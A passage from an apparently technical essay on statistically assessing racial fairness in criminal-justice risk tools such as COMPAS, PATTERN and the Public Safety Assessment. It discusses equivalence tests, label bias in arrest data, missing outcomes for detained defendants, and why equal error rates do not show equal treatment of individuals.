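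4. Conclude that the rates are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

The confidence interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for a gap in each direction, each with a 5 percent chance of error.

With 300 people in each group and identical observed rates of 30 percent, the 90 percent interval for the difference extends about 6 points in each direction, which is too wide to show that the rates are within five points of each other. To have an 80 percent chance of showing this when the true rates are equal, the analyst would need about 1,440 people without a re-arrest in each group.

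A significance test and an equivalence test answer different questions, so all four combinations of results are possible:

| Rates | Number of people | Difference in points (95% interval) | Significantly different? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 300 and 300 | 0 (−7.3 to 7.3) | No | No |
| 30% and 40% | 300 and 300 | 10 (2.4 to 17.6) | Yes | No |
| 30% and 31% | 3,000 and 3,000 | 1 (−1.3 to 3.3) | No | Yes |
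| 33.7% and 34.4% | 57,577 and 27,260 | 0.7 (0.04 to 1.4) | Yes | Yes |

The last row, from Berk and Elzarka's arraignment tables, compares classification errors for people with no arrest. The race labels in those tables may be wrong, so the row illustrates only the arithmetic. With samples this large, a gap of less than one point is statistically significant, although few people would call it unfair.

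The COMPAS labels fall between these cases. The 90 percent interval for the gap in wrong high-risk labels runs from 0.6 to 7.1 points, so the data do not show that the labels were equally reliable to within five points. A conventional test at the 5 percent level also falls just short of showing that they differed.

The margin, or the largest gap in error rates that still counts as a match, is a judgement about how much extra error one group should have to bear, and no statistical rule sets it. An analyst who picks the margin after seeing the gap can make it wide enough for almost any classifier to pass. The margin is easier to judge when expressed as a number of people. Among the 1,795 Black defendants in ProPublica's data who had no re-arrest, a margin of five percentage points would allow about 90 additional false alarms.

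A full check of a three-class table takes six comparisons. If they were independent and there were no real gaps, at least one would still be significant by chance about 26 percent of the time. Showing equivalence on all six comparisons also takes more data than showing it on one.

### Points and ratios

If a classifier wrongly flags 3 percent of White defendants and 5 percent of Black defendants, the gap is only two percentage points, but a Black defendant is two-thirds more likely to be wrongly flagged. The shares not wrongly flagged are 97 and 95 percent, a ratio of .98. A vendor or a critic could therefore choose whichever comparison supports their case.

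A difference in percentage points is better for estimating how many people a gap affects, while a ratio is better for showing how unevenly the risk falls on individuals. Error rates of 3 and 5 percent, for example, mean 300 and 500 false alarms among 10,000 people in each group, a difference of 200. When errors are rare, a limit on the point difference alone can be too loose. A five-point limit would allow rates of 3 and 8 percent, even though the second is more than double the first. Analysts comparing rare errors should therefore limit both the difference and the ratio.

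Ratios of small rates are also imprecise. With 300 people in each group, rates of 3 percent for White defendants and 5 percent for Black defendants correspond to 9 and 15 people. The 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from about 0.7 to 3.7, so the Black rate could be anywhere from a quarter lower than the White rate to nearly four times as high.

### Retraining the classifier

An interval for sampling error treats the classifier as fixed, which is appropriate for a court assessing the program it already uses. Anyone who claims that a *method* produces equal errors also has to consider that retraining would have produced a somewhat different classifier. Berk and Elzarka warned that retuning can move the proportions by several points. On new random splits, they found that some gaps favoured Black defendants and others favoured White defendants. They also pointed out that developers seldom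 revisit a trained classifier, so a gap that arose by accident in training carries over into practice.

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured this variation on several datasets, including ProPublica's COMPAS data. They set some cases aside for testing and drew 101 random samples, with replacement, from the rest. They trained one classifier on each sample and used all 101 to make forecasts for the same test cases. They repeated the process with ten different divisions of the data.

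Their measure of agreement, self-consistency, is the probability that two of these classifiers make the same forecast for a given person. If B₁ of the B classifiers forecast re-arrest and B₀ do not, it equals

1 − 2B₀B₁/[B(B − 1)].

Self-consistency is 1 when all 101 models agree and just under .5 when they split 51 to 50. For random forests, a method that combines many decision trees, about half of the people in the COMPAS test data had a self-consistency below .7, the value for a split of roughly 82 to 19. Nearly a quarter were close to .5, so their forecasts depended almost entirely on which training cases had been drawn. The distribution was nearly the same for White and non-White defendants.

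Cooper and colleagues concluded that most of the standard datasets, including COMPAS, are close to fair once errors are averaged over many classifiers. Their COMPAS figures do not support this if "false positive rate" has its usual meaning. In their tables, the false positive and false negative rates add up to the overall error. That can happen only if both were divided by everyone in the group, instead of by the people with each outcome. The published figures make it possible to recover the base rates, 49 percent for non-White and 39 percent for White defendants, and from them the usual rates:

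| Average random forest | Non-White (%) | White (%) |
|---|---|---|
| False positives as a share of the whole group, as published | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| False positive rate, recalculated | 35 | 26 |
| False negatives as a share of the whole group, as published | 19.0 | 19.9 |
| False negative rate, recalculated | 39 | 51 |

The published gaps of 2 points and 1 point grow to 9 and 12 points. Averaging removes the chance effects of a single training run, but a substantial racial gap remains.

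Individual forests varied widely around the average. Among the 1,010 forests, the one with the largest published gap against non-White defendants had false positives for 20.1 percent of that group and 10.1 percent of White defendants. In the forest with the largest gap in the other direction, the shares were 17.4 and 21.2 percent. The two forests had similar overall error rates, at 36.9 and 36.0 percent. With the same base rates, these shares convert to false positive rates of roughly 39 and 17 percent for the first forest, and 34 and 35 percent for the second. Someone who trained only the second might have reported that the method produces equal false positive rates. Part of this variation is ordinary sampling error, because the two forests were tested on different people.

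Cooper and colleagues also took a majority vote of the 101 forests and withheld a forecast whenever self-consistency was below .75, which left about 54 percent of each group without one. Among the remaining defendants, overall error fell from about 36 to 24 percent. But by the same conversion, the false positive rate was still about 20 percent for non-White defendants and 10 percent for White defendants, so unstable forecasts were not the main source of the racial gap.

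Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, cite work by Emily Black and colleagues reporting that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models. A developer who finds a gap in error rates can therefore look for an equally accurate classifier with a smaller gap. The developer then has to test the chosen classifier on new cases, because the smallest gap among hundreds of candidates will be small partly by luck. An analyst studying a language model asked to forecast re-arrest would likewise need to repeat the comparison with several prompt wordings, since rewording the prompt can change the model's answers.

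### Race, sex and age together

Two racial groups can have the same false positive rate even if the classifier treats the men and women within them very differently. Suppose each group has 500 men and 500 women who were not re-arrested. If the classifier flags 35 percent of the Black men, 15 percent of the Black women, and 25 percent of both White men and White women, the false positive rate is 25 percent for each race. Black men are still wrongly flagged more often than White men, and Black women less often than White women.

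The rates below come from COMPAS counts in *Equal Confusion Fairness* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022). Gursoy and Kakadiaris used the tool's separate score for violent crime and the records of 4,020 people in Broward County, and counted a medium or high score as a forecast of violence.

| | Black men | White men | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,525 | 1,123 | 393 | 336 |
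| People with a violent charge within two years | 357 | 151 | 47 | 23 |
| False positive rate (%) | 33 | 16 | 23 | 13 |
| False negative rate (%) | 35 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| Forecasts of violence that were wrong (%) | 63 | 74 | 81 | 84 |

The false positive rate is 31 percent for Black defendants and 15 percent for White defendants. When defendants are also split by sex, the gap is 17 points among men and 10 among women. Forecasts of violence were wrong for 65 percent of the Black defendants who received them, but for 81 percent of the Black women who did. A judge who applied the 65 percent figure to a Black woman would therefore trust the forecast too much.

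Dividing the data by sex leaves too few women to estimate the racial gap in false negative rates precisely. The gap is 28 points among men and 6 among women, but the women's figure is based on only 47 Black women and 23 White women with a violent charge. Its 95 percent interval extends about 24 points in each direction, so the gap among women could be as large as the gap among men, or it could be reversed.

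Adding age makes the problem worse, since three age bands would leave about eight White women with a violent charge in each. An analyst can pool several years of cases or choose a few important subgroups in advance. If the numbers are still too small, the analyst should report the interval and say it is too wide to support a conclusion, rather than report that no gap was found.

### One test for the whole table

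Gursoy and Kakadiaris worry that people will choose whichever fairness measure gives the answer they want, so their equal confusion test compares whole confusion tables. The analyst makes a table of counts with a row for each group and a column for each cell of the confusion table. For a two-class forecast, the columns are true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. A chi-square test then checks whether group and cell are related, with (q − 1)(r − 1) degrees of freedom for q groups and r cells.

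If the result is significant, they measure the size of the association with Cramér's V,

V = √[(χ²/n) / min(q − 1, r − 1)],

where n is the number of people. V runs from 0, for no association, to 1. They then look for individual cells whose counts are further from the expected number than chance would explain. For the violence score, V was .12 by sex, .13 by race and .16 by race and sex together. All three tests were significant, and they described the unfairness as small.

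That description shows a weakness of V. When calculated from only their counts for Black and White defendants, V is .22, which is still small by the usual convention for two groups, where a moderate association starts at .30. Yet the false positive rate for Black defendants is twice the rate for White defendants. V measures how strongly group and table cell are associated and doesn't account for how much harm an error does.

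A more serious limitation is that the test requires equal base rates. Two tables cannot have the same share of people in every cell if their row totals differ. In these data, 21 percent of Black and 12 percent of White defendants had a violent charge. A classifier that forecast every case correctly would still fail the test decisively, with a chi-square of 49. A failed test therefore does not show that the classifier caused the difference. Gursoy and Kakadiaris acknowledge that classifiers can fully meet their criterion only in very restrictive cases.

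The follow-up on individual cells can also mislead. It detects nothing unusual in the number of false negatives for Black or White defendants, because false negatives make up about 8 percent of each group. But the false negative rates are 38 percent for Black defendants and 63 percent for White defendants. As in Cooper and colleagues' tables, dividing by the whole group hides a large gap among the people who could have been false negatives.

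The test's result also depends on sample size. It is significant for the arraignment tables, although V is only .01. In small samples, a pass does not establish equivalence, and the chi-square calculation becomes unreliable. Gursoy and Kakadiaris recommend expected counts of at least five in 80 percent of the cells and at least one in every cell. Their comparison by race breaks both rules because it includes only 26 Asian and 7 Native American defendants. Leaving those groups out would not change the result, since the difference between Black and White defendants is so large. Gursoy and Kakadiaris also require reliable outcome data, and a larger sample cannot make up for errors in the recorded outcomes.

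### What official validations compare

Official reviews of risk tools usually rely on other statistics, most commonly the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who was re-arrested has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. An AUC of .5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Two racial groups can have equal AUCs but very different error rates. If someone added ten points to every Black defendant's score, the AUC for Black defendants would stay the same, because their order would not change, but more of them would cross the threshold.

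Reviewers also use regression to test whether people with the same score are re-arrested equally often, whatever their race. This test is closer to a calibration check than to a comparison of false positive rates. RTI's *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment* (2023), which covers 20,209 cases in Fulton County, Georgia, includes such a test.

The federal prison system uses a tool called PATTERN to sort prisoners into four risk levels. Eligible prisoners in the two lower levels can earn an extra five days of credit for every 30 days in approved programmes. A 2018 law requires the Justice Department to review the tool every year. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year, of whom 40 percent were Black and 32 percent White. Within three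 years, 45 percent had been rearrested or returned to federal custody. The tool's AUCs ranged from .745 to .776.

The review found that PATTERN overpredicted general recidivism for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to White people. Black prisoners, for example, were less likely to be re-arrested than White prisoners with the same score. Earlier reviews had found the same problem, and a revised version of the tool neither solved it nor made it worse. The Justice Department changed the cutoffs between risk levels, which reduced the racial impact. The Bureau of Prisons has started work on measuring reconviction instead of re-arrest, which might reduce the overprediction. The National Institute of Justice still describes PATTERN as a strong and valid predictor, so in practice the government has tolerated a known racial difference while it looks for a remedy.

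Reviews of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool used in many states, have also accepted some racial differences. The tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and flags some defendants as likely to commit a violent crime. *Public safety assessment*, a study of 164,597 Kentucky cases, found that the relationship between the missed-court score and whether defendants missed court depended on race, but concluded that this did not lead to disparate impact.

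Severson and Ferguson's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* examined 22,387 felony cases in New Mexico from 2017 to 2023. The AUCs ranged from .58 to .69. The two scores predicted about equally well across racial groups, but the violence flag performed poorly for Black defendants, a problem the county would have missed by checking only the scores.

An earlier study of 10,289 cases in the same county found no statistically significant differences in predictive validity by race. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, describe that result as suggesting "reasonable calibration". The result is weaker evidence of calibration than it sounds, because a non-significant difference does not establish equivalence, and even similar predictive validity does not establish calibration.

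In their own study, Severson and colleagues examined 10,872 felony cases from two other New Mexico judicial districts. Race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6 percent of the cases, so they could not compare the tool's performance by race. They recommended that the state keep using the tool, and that jails and courts start recording demographic data consistently enough for a later study to make the comparison.

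## When the recorded outcome is wrong or missing

A confusion table compares forecasts with arrests, so matching tables show that a classifier agrees equally well with the arrest records of both groups. But police sometimes arrest people who have committed no crime, and many people commit crimes without being arrested. If either error is more common for one group, the classifier's error rates can be equal when measured against arrests but unequal when measured against actual crimes. Researchers call such errors label bias, because a recorded outcome is called a label in machine learning. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats some label bias as inevitable, and as especially harmful when the records are biased against a vulnerable group.

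### Identical records, different errors

Suppose an agency applies a classifier to two groups of 1,000 defendants and gets the same table for each:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest recorded | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| No arrest recorded | 220 | 480 | 700 |

Both groups have a false positive rate of 220/700, or 31 percent, and a false negative rate of 120/300, or 40 percent. Suppose the first group's records are correct, but 60 of the 180 flagged people with an arrest in the second group had committed no offence. Moving those 60 to the bottom row gives the second group's true table:

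| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed an offence | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Committed no offence | 280 | 480 | 760 |

The second group's actual false positive rate is 280/760, or 37 percent, and its actual false negative rate is 120/240, or 50 percent. High-risk labels are wrong 70 percent of the time in this group, compared with 55 percent in the first. An analyst with only the records would find no difference between the groups.

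Mistaken arrests could easily fall more often on people a risk tool flags, because many tools rely heavily on prior arrests. Someone whom police often stop, perhaps because of where he lives, is likely to have a longer record, which raises his risk score. He is also more likely to face another unjustified arrest, which would then seem to confirm the score.

Offences that never lead to an arrest distort the table differently. The next table shows the second group's true rates under several assumptions about its records. The last three rows assume that every arrest was justified but that 100 of the 700 people with no arrest had committed an offence.

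| Errors in the records | False positive rate (%) | False negative rate (%) | High-risk labels wrong (%) | Low-risk labels wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 40 | 55 | 20 |
| 60 arrests without an offence, all flagged | 37 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| 60 arrests without an offence, none flagged | 29 | 25 | 55 | 10 |
| 100 undetected offenders, all flagged | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 100 undetected offenders, 60 flagged | 27 | 40 | 40 | 27 |
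| 100 undetected offenders, none flagged | 37 | 55 | 55 | 37 |

If 60 of the 100 undetected offenders are flagged, the classifier flags them at the same rate as the offenders whom police arrested. Counting them as offenders leaves the false negative rate at 40 percent but lowers the false positive rate, because some of the apparent false alarms were correct. Under that assumption, the recorded false positive rate is too high for any group with undetected offenders, and the error grows with their number.

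### Who gets arrested for violent crime

Many researchers regard arrests for violence as the least biased outcome available. Police have less discretion over violent crimes, and the racial make-up of people arrested for them roughly matches what victims report in national surveys. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this view on about 3.5 million violent incidents from an FBI database of crimes known to police. The incidents came from 16 states between 2007 and 2016, and each had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. The table shows the percentage of incidents that led to an arrest.

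| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73 | 67 |
| Rape | 27 | 25 |
| Robbery | 36 | 19 |
| Aggravated assault | 62 | 44 |
| Simple assault | 57 | 43 |

Police were more likely to arrest White offenders than Black offenders in every category. These records therefore miss a larger share of Black violent offenders than of White ones, the opposite of what most critics of arrest data would expect.

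Much of the gap comes from geography. Police in Memphis made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults, compared with 54 percent in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But 51 percent of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders took place in Memphis, compared with 5 percent of those by White offenders, so the city's low arrest rate lowers the statewide arrest rate mainly for Black offenders. Detroit has the same effect in Michigan.

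Differences in arrest rates between cities can distort a confusion table even if no officer treats two suspects differently because of race. If two people each commit one assault that police know about, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, the person in Nashville is about twice as likely to be recorded as re-arrested. A classifier trained on both cities' records will tend to underestimate the danger from people in Memphis, and tables by race will partly reflect where people live.

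A tool trained to forecast "violent arrest" may underestimate the risk from sex offenders, because arrests for rape are much rarer than arrests for assault. Fogliato and colleagues recommend that developers either account for this or forecast the specific crime that concerns them.

The database doesn't show why the racial gaps exist. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, Black residents may cooperate less because they trust the police less, or departments may record crimes differently. When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the estimated effect of the offender's race changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on which crimes they examined. The database also doesn't show which arrests were wrongful, and it leaves out crimes nobody reported. In 2019, victims reported about two in five violent crimes to the police.

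Berk and Elzarka similarly think their arraignment data may understate the rate of violent crime among Black defendants, because police solve fewer crimes in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Witnesses there may be afraid to come forward, and a drive-by shooting is usually harder to solve than a killing by the victim's partner.

### Drugs and minor offences

For less serious crimes, the evidence points the other way. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that White people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) describes research from Seattle which found that concentrating police in certain areas led to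 higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did. It also cites a study that measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods, even after the researchers accounted for how much people sped.

Berk and Elzarka caution against treating heavy policing as evidence of racial hostility. They point out that emergency calls largely determine where police go, and that people in disadvantaged neighbourhoods make more of these calls. They accept that this could still give Black defendants longer arrest records. But their argument is about motive, which doesn't affect how a confusion table is calculated. If police detect more of one group's offences because more officers are nearby, the records are skewed regardless of why the officers are there.

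The likely direction of the error therefore depends on which outcome the table uses. If classifiers flag undetected offenders about as often as detected ones, a table for violent arrests may overstate the false positive rate more for Black defendants, while a table for drug arrests may overstate it more for White defendants. An outcome such as "any new arrest" includes both kinds of arrest, and readers cannot tell from the table alone which effect is larger.

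### How much mislabelling would change the result

An analyst who cannot correct the records can still use a sensitivity analysis to work out how wrong they would have to be to change a conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues (2020) give a method for doing this with a risk tool. To simplify their main results, they assume that there are no false arrests and that all undetected reoffenders are White. The number of undetected reoffenders can also be read as how many more there are among White defendants than among Black defendants.

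In the notation used earlier for a confusion table, a and b are the flagged and unflagged people with an arrest, and c and d are the flagged and unflagged people without one. If h of the people without an arrest are undetected offenders, the true rates must lie within these limits:

(c − h)/(c + d − h) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ c/(c + d − h)

b/(a + b + h) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (b + h)/(a + b + h)

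Both rates are at their lowest if the classifier flagged all h people and at their highest if it flagged none of them.

Fogliato and colleagues applied this to ProPublica's COMPAS data and asked what would happen if White defendants had reoffended as often as Black defendants. About 295 of the 2,454 White defendants would have to be undetected reoffenders. The table below applies their formulas to ProPublica's counts.

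| | False positive rate (%) | False negative rate (%) | High-risk labels wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, as recorded | 45 | 28 | 37 |
| White defendants, as recorded | 23 | 48 | 41 |
| White, all 295 flagged | 5 | 37 | 6 |
| White, 52 percent of the 295 flagged | 16 | 48 | 23 |
| White, none of the 295 flagged | 29 | 60 | 41 |

In the fourth row, COMPAS flags undetected White offenders as often as it flags White defendants with a recorded re-arrest. The gap in false positive rates between Black and White defendants grows from 22 to 29 percentage points. High-risk labels are now wrong much more often for Black defendants than for White defendants, though Northpointe had defended the labels as about equally reliable for both groups.

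The racial gaps in both error rates remain even at the limits. The two groups have the same base rate in this exercise, so this result weakens the common explanation that unequal base rates alone cause the gaps. Accounting for undetected White offending cannot reduce both gaps at once. The White false positive rate would rise only if the classifier had flagged fewer than 23 percent of the undetected offenders, while the White false negative rate would fall only if it had flagged more than 52 percent of them.

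The assumption that undetected offenders are White suits drug offences better than assaults. If the undetected offenders were instead all Black, and COMPAS flagged 72 percent of them, as it did for Black defendants with a recorded re-arrest, it would take about 790 of them to bring the Black false positive rate down to the White rate of 23 percent. That is 44 percent of the Black defendants with no recorded re-arrest. The table cannot rule this out, but it would take a great deal of undetected crime to explain the whole gap.

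Findings of equal calibration can be much more fragile. COMPAS passed a chi-square test of whether Black and White defendants with the same score had the same re-arrest rate. Fogliato and colleagues found that just 20 undetected White offenders, all with a score of 8, would be enough to make it fail, which is less than one percent of the White defendants. When they required the undetected offenders to be spread more evenly, the number rose to only 30. Both figures assume the most damaging arrangement possible, so they show only that the result could be overturned. A different test, based on regression, could fail only if undetected offenders made up at least about 4 percent of White defendants.

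Mislabelling can also account for an apparent bias. Using sentencing data from Pennsylvania, Fogliato and colleagues built a risk tool that overestimated re-arrest for White offenders compared with Black offenders. (One passage in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the paper's correction works only for an overestimate.) If police had failed to arrest 6.9 percent of White reoffenders, and these people had certain scores, the tool would have passed the calibration test for reoffending. In that case, adjusting the tool to match the arrest records might have made its forecasts of reoffending less fair.

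The same exercise works for tables that match. In the invented example with identical records, if 34 of the second group's 300 arrests were mistaken and all 34 people had been flagged, the two groups' actual false negative rates would differ by five points. An analyst can then judge whether a mistake rate of 11 percent is plausible. Surveys in which people report their own crimes can help answer such questions, but many cover only young people in a few places, such as Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona.

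### Predictors that follow policing

Label bias also affects the choice of predictors. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding information can make a forecast worse when a tool forecasts arrests but its users care about crime. Developers usually assume that more information improves a forecast, or at worst does no harm.

Suppose two people each have two prior arrests. Police make an arrest for half of all offences where the first person lives and for a quarter where the second lives, so their records suggest about four past offences for the first and eight for the second. If similar people average six offences, and each person's future offending falls halfway between that average and their own past, the first will commit five future offences and the second seven. At the same arrest rates, the first can expect 2.5 arrests and the second 1.75. Adding neighbourhood to the tool would therefore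 improve its forecasts of arrest, but it would rank the first person as the higher risk even though the second will commit more offences.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that, among people who are alike on the other predictors, a predictor is positively related to the recorded outcome but negatively related to the true one, or the reverse. If the forecast is linear in that predictor, leaving it out will generally make forecasts of the true outcome more accurate. Analysts can check how the predictor relates to arrests, but they usually have to assume how it relates to crime.

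They illustrated the problem with records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. One model used age and prior arrests, and a second also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Since nobody knew who had reoffended, they simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The first model forecast crime better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people arrested elsewhere. The second did better when they assumed that people arrested in those areas were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

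Medical data allowed a more direct test because they included both spending on care, which is a biased outcome, and a better measure of need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict spending, using a synthetic copy of real patient records. The model with fewer predictors identified more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it also selected more Black patients. A confusion table based on spending would have made the wrong model look better, and one based on arrests could do the same.

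Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that if re-arrest is a biased outcome, errors measured against it do not reliably show how much accuracy a tool loses when it is made fairer. They trained a model on the COMPAS data and then adjusted it to label Black and other defendants high risk at nearly the same rate. Total errors rose from 170 to 252 for Black defendants and from 151 to 172 for everyone else. They say these extra errors need not be a real loss of accuracy, because arrest data exaggerate the risk posed by Black defendants. That is possible, but they counted errors using outcomes from ProPublica's data, which are also based on arrests. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the adjusted model was better or worse at forecasting crime.

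### Defendants who were never released

The outcome is missing when a judge detains someone until trial, because nobody can observe whether that person would have been re-arrested if released. Analysts usually leave such people out. Berk and Elzarka's tables, for example, include only people whom magistrates had released. Leaving out detained people can distort a comparison by race if judges apply different standards to Black and White defendants.

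Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group, of whom 400 would be re-arrested if released and 600 would not. The classifier flags 240 of the 400 and 180 of the 600, so both groups have a true false positive rate of 30 percent and a true false negative rate of 40 percent. Judges release everyone who is not flagged. They also release 80 percent of flagged White defendants but only 40 percent of flagged Black defendants, chosen at random in each group. The analyst sees only those released:

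| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and re-arrested | 192 | 96 |
| Flagged, not re-arrested | 144 | 72 |
| Not flagged, re-arrested | 160 | 160 |
| Not flagged or re-arrested | 420 | 420 |
| False positive rate among those released | 26% | 15% |
| False negative rate among those released | 45% | 63% |

Judges treated Black defendants more harshly and jailed many of the harmless ones whom the classifier had flagged. Those defendants are missing from the table, so the classifier appears to treat Black defendants more leniently.

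Unequal release standards can also hide a real gap. If the classifier had flagged 270 of the 600 harmless Black defendants, the actual false positive rate would be 45 percent, compared with 30 percent for White defendants. Among released defendants, however, the rates would be nearly equal, at 25 and 26 percent.

The prediction errors are unaffected in this example only because the judges chose at random among the flagged defendants. Real judges have information that the classifier lacks. If the judges in the example had released the same number of flagged Black defendants but chosen mainly the safer ones, so that 108 of the 168 were not re-arrested, the prediction error for high-risk labels would rise from 43 to 64 percent.

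Evidence suggests that release standards have differed in practice. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) found that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between White and Black defendants in New York City came from the disparate impact of release decisions. That share remained after they accounted for differences in the risk of pretrial misconduct, such as missing court or being arrested again.

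Researchers estimated the missing outcomes for detained defendants by using New York's nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Because of this assignment, each judge sees defendants with about the same average risk, but some judges release more than others. Suppose three judges release 70, 80 and 90 percent of Black defendants, and the misconduct rates among those released are 16, 18 and 20 percent. Extending the trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 22 percent for all Black defendants, including those who were detained.

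An algorithm's recommendation is available for every defendant, whether or not a judge released them. An analyst therefore needs only two more numbers to complete the two-by-two table for each race: the share of defendants who would commit misconduct if released, and the share who would do so and whom the algorithm would detain. Comparing two races requires four numbers. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) also reduces the problem to four quantities, which it estimates from the differences between judges.

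Arnold and colleagues applied the method to a machine-learning algorithm that did not use race or ethnicity as an input. They found that it recommended release 8 percentage points more often for White defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This disparity accounted for 77 percent of the total racial gap in the algorithm's recommendations. A simpler model, based on a widely used pretrial tool, had a similar disparity. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) later used the same differences between judges to build algorithms that removed the disparity and made more accurate predictions.

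The estimates depend on judges being assigned nearly at random and on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges. The method also recovers only the outcomes that the authorities would have recorded, so if misconduct includes new arrests, any bias in who gets arrested remains in the estimates.

### Internal and external fairness

In their paper with Tchetgen Tchetgen, Berk and colleagues distinguish two kinds of fairness. A confusion table can establish whether a classifier has *internal fairness*, meaning that the proportions match for Black and White defendants when an analyst compares its forecasts with the outcomes in the test data. Many people want to know whether it has *external fairness*, meaning that the proportions would match if the criminal justice system treated Black people after release as it treats similar White people.

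External fairness replaces the recorded outcome Y with a counterfactual outcome Y*, which is whether a Black defendant would have been arrested under that equal treatment. The false positive rate, for example, becomes the share of people with Y* = "no arrest" for whom the classifier forecast an arrest. No dataset contains Y*, because nobody can observe the same person under two systems of policing.

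External fairness differs from a comparison with actual crime. Suppose 100 Black defendants sell drugs after release. Police arrest 40 of them, but would have arrested only 20 if they had policed these defendants like similar White people. The records show 40 positive outcomes, a true count of offenders would be 100, and external fairness uses 20. If the classifier flagged someone whom police caught only because of the heavier policing, the forecast matches both the records and the actual crime, but it counts as a false positive under external fairness. Anyone who says that arrest data are biased therefore has to specify which of the two standards they mean.

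Berk and colleagues prove that test data can establish external fairness for error rates, prediction errors and cost ratios only under strong, untestable assumptions. One is roughly that defendants would keep the same order of risk if the system treated them as members of another race. Calibration has a similar problem. If heavy policing produces both long arrest records and new arrests, a tool that gives less weight to those records may forecast the recorded outcomes less well, even if it would be better calibrated in a fairer system.

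They conclude that a classifier may be fair in itself even when the test data suggest otherwise, since it does not control where police patrol or how easily people can get guns. By the same reasoning, it may look fair in the test data but fail the external standard.

The predicted class share is the only measure that does not depend on outcomes, so an analyst can compare it between groups without knowing who was arrested, who committed a crime or what would have happened under different policing. The analyst can also include people whom judges detained.

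## Equal rates and unequal treatment of individuals

Even with perfect records, an analyst could not tell from the confusion tables whether a classifier treats people at the same risk alike. Suppose judges released every defendant, and police arrested everyone who committed a new offence and nobody else, so the analyst knew every outcome. Each proportion in the tables would still be an average over people with very different risks. Two groups' averages can differ even when the classifier treats everyone at the same risk identically, and can match when it doesn't.

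### One threshold and a lottery

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 defendants. A defendant's risk is the share of people with the same predictors whom police arrest again. In Group A, 500 people have a 20 percent risk and 500 have a 60 percent risk. In Group B, 200 people have a 20 percent risk and 800 have a 60 percent risk. The classifier estimates every risk correctly and labels anyone above 50 percent high risk, so in both groups it flags everyone at 60 percent and nobody at 20 percent.

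The false positive rate is 33 percent in group A (200/600) and 67 percent in group B (320/480). The rates differ only because the groups have different mixes of risk levels. Only people with a 60 percent risk can be false positives, and they make up a third of the people who were not re-arrested in group A but two-thirds in group B.

An agency that wanted equal false positive rates could label as high-risk only 400 of the 800 people in group B at 60 percent risk, chosen by lottery. Group B's false positive rate would fall to 160/480, or 33 percent, the same as group A's. But a person at 60 percent risk would be certain to get a high-risk label in group A and have only a 50 percent chance of getting one in group B.

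| | Group A | Group B, single threshold | Group B, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and re-arrested | 300 | 480 | 240 |
| Flagged, not re-arrested | 200 | 320 | 160 |
| Not flagged, re-arrested | 100 | 40 | 280 |
| Not flagged or re-arrested | 400 | 160 | 320 |
| False positive rate (%) | 33 | 67 | 33 |
| False negative rate (%) | 25 | 8 | 54 |
| High-risk labels wrong (%) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Low-risk labels wrong (%) | 20 | 20 | 47 |
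| Share flagged among people at 60% risk (%) | 100 | 100 | 50 |

An analyst who compared only false positive rates would object to the single threshold and approve the lottery. Adding false negative rates would not help much, because they differ between the groups under both rules. The last row contains the direct answer, but nobody can calculate it from a confusion table, which records labels and outcomes without the risk estimates behind them.

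The agency could also equalise the rates in the other direction, by flagging a random 250 of the 500 people at 20 percent risk in group A. Both false positive rates would then be 67 percent. Of the 250 people newly flagged, 200 would not have been re-arrested.

### Infra-marginality

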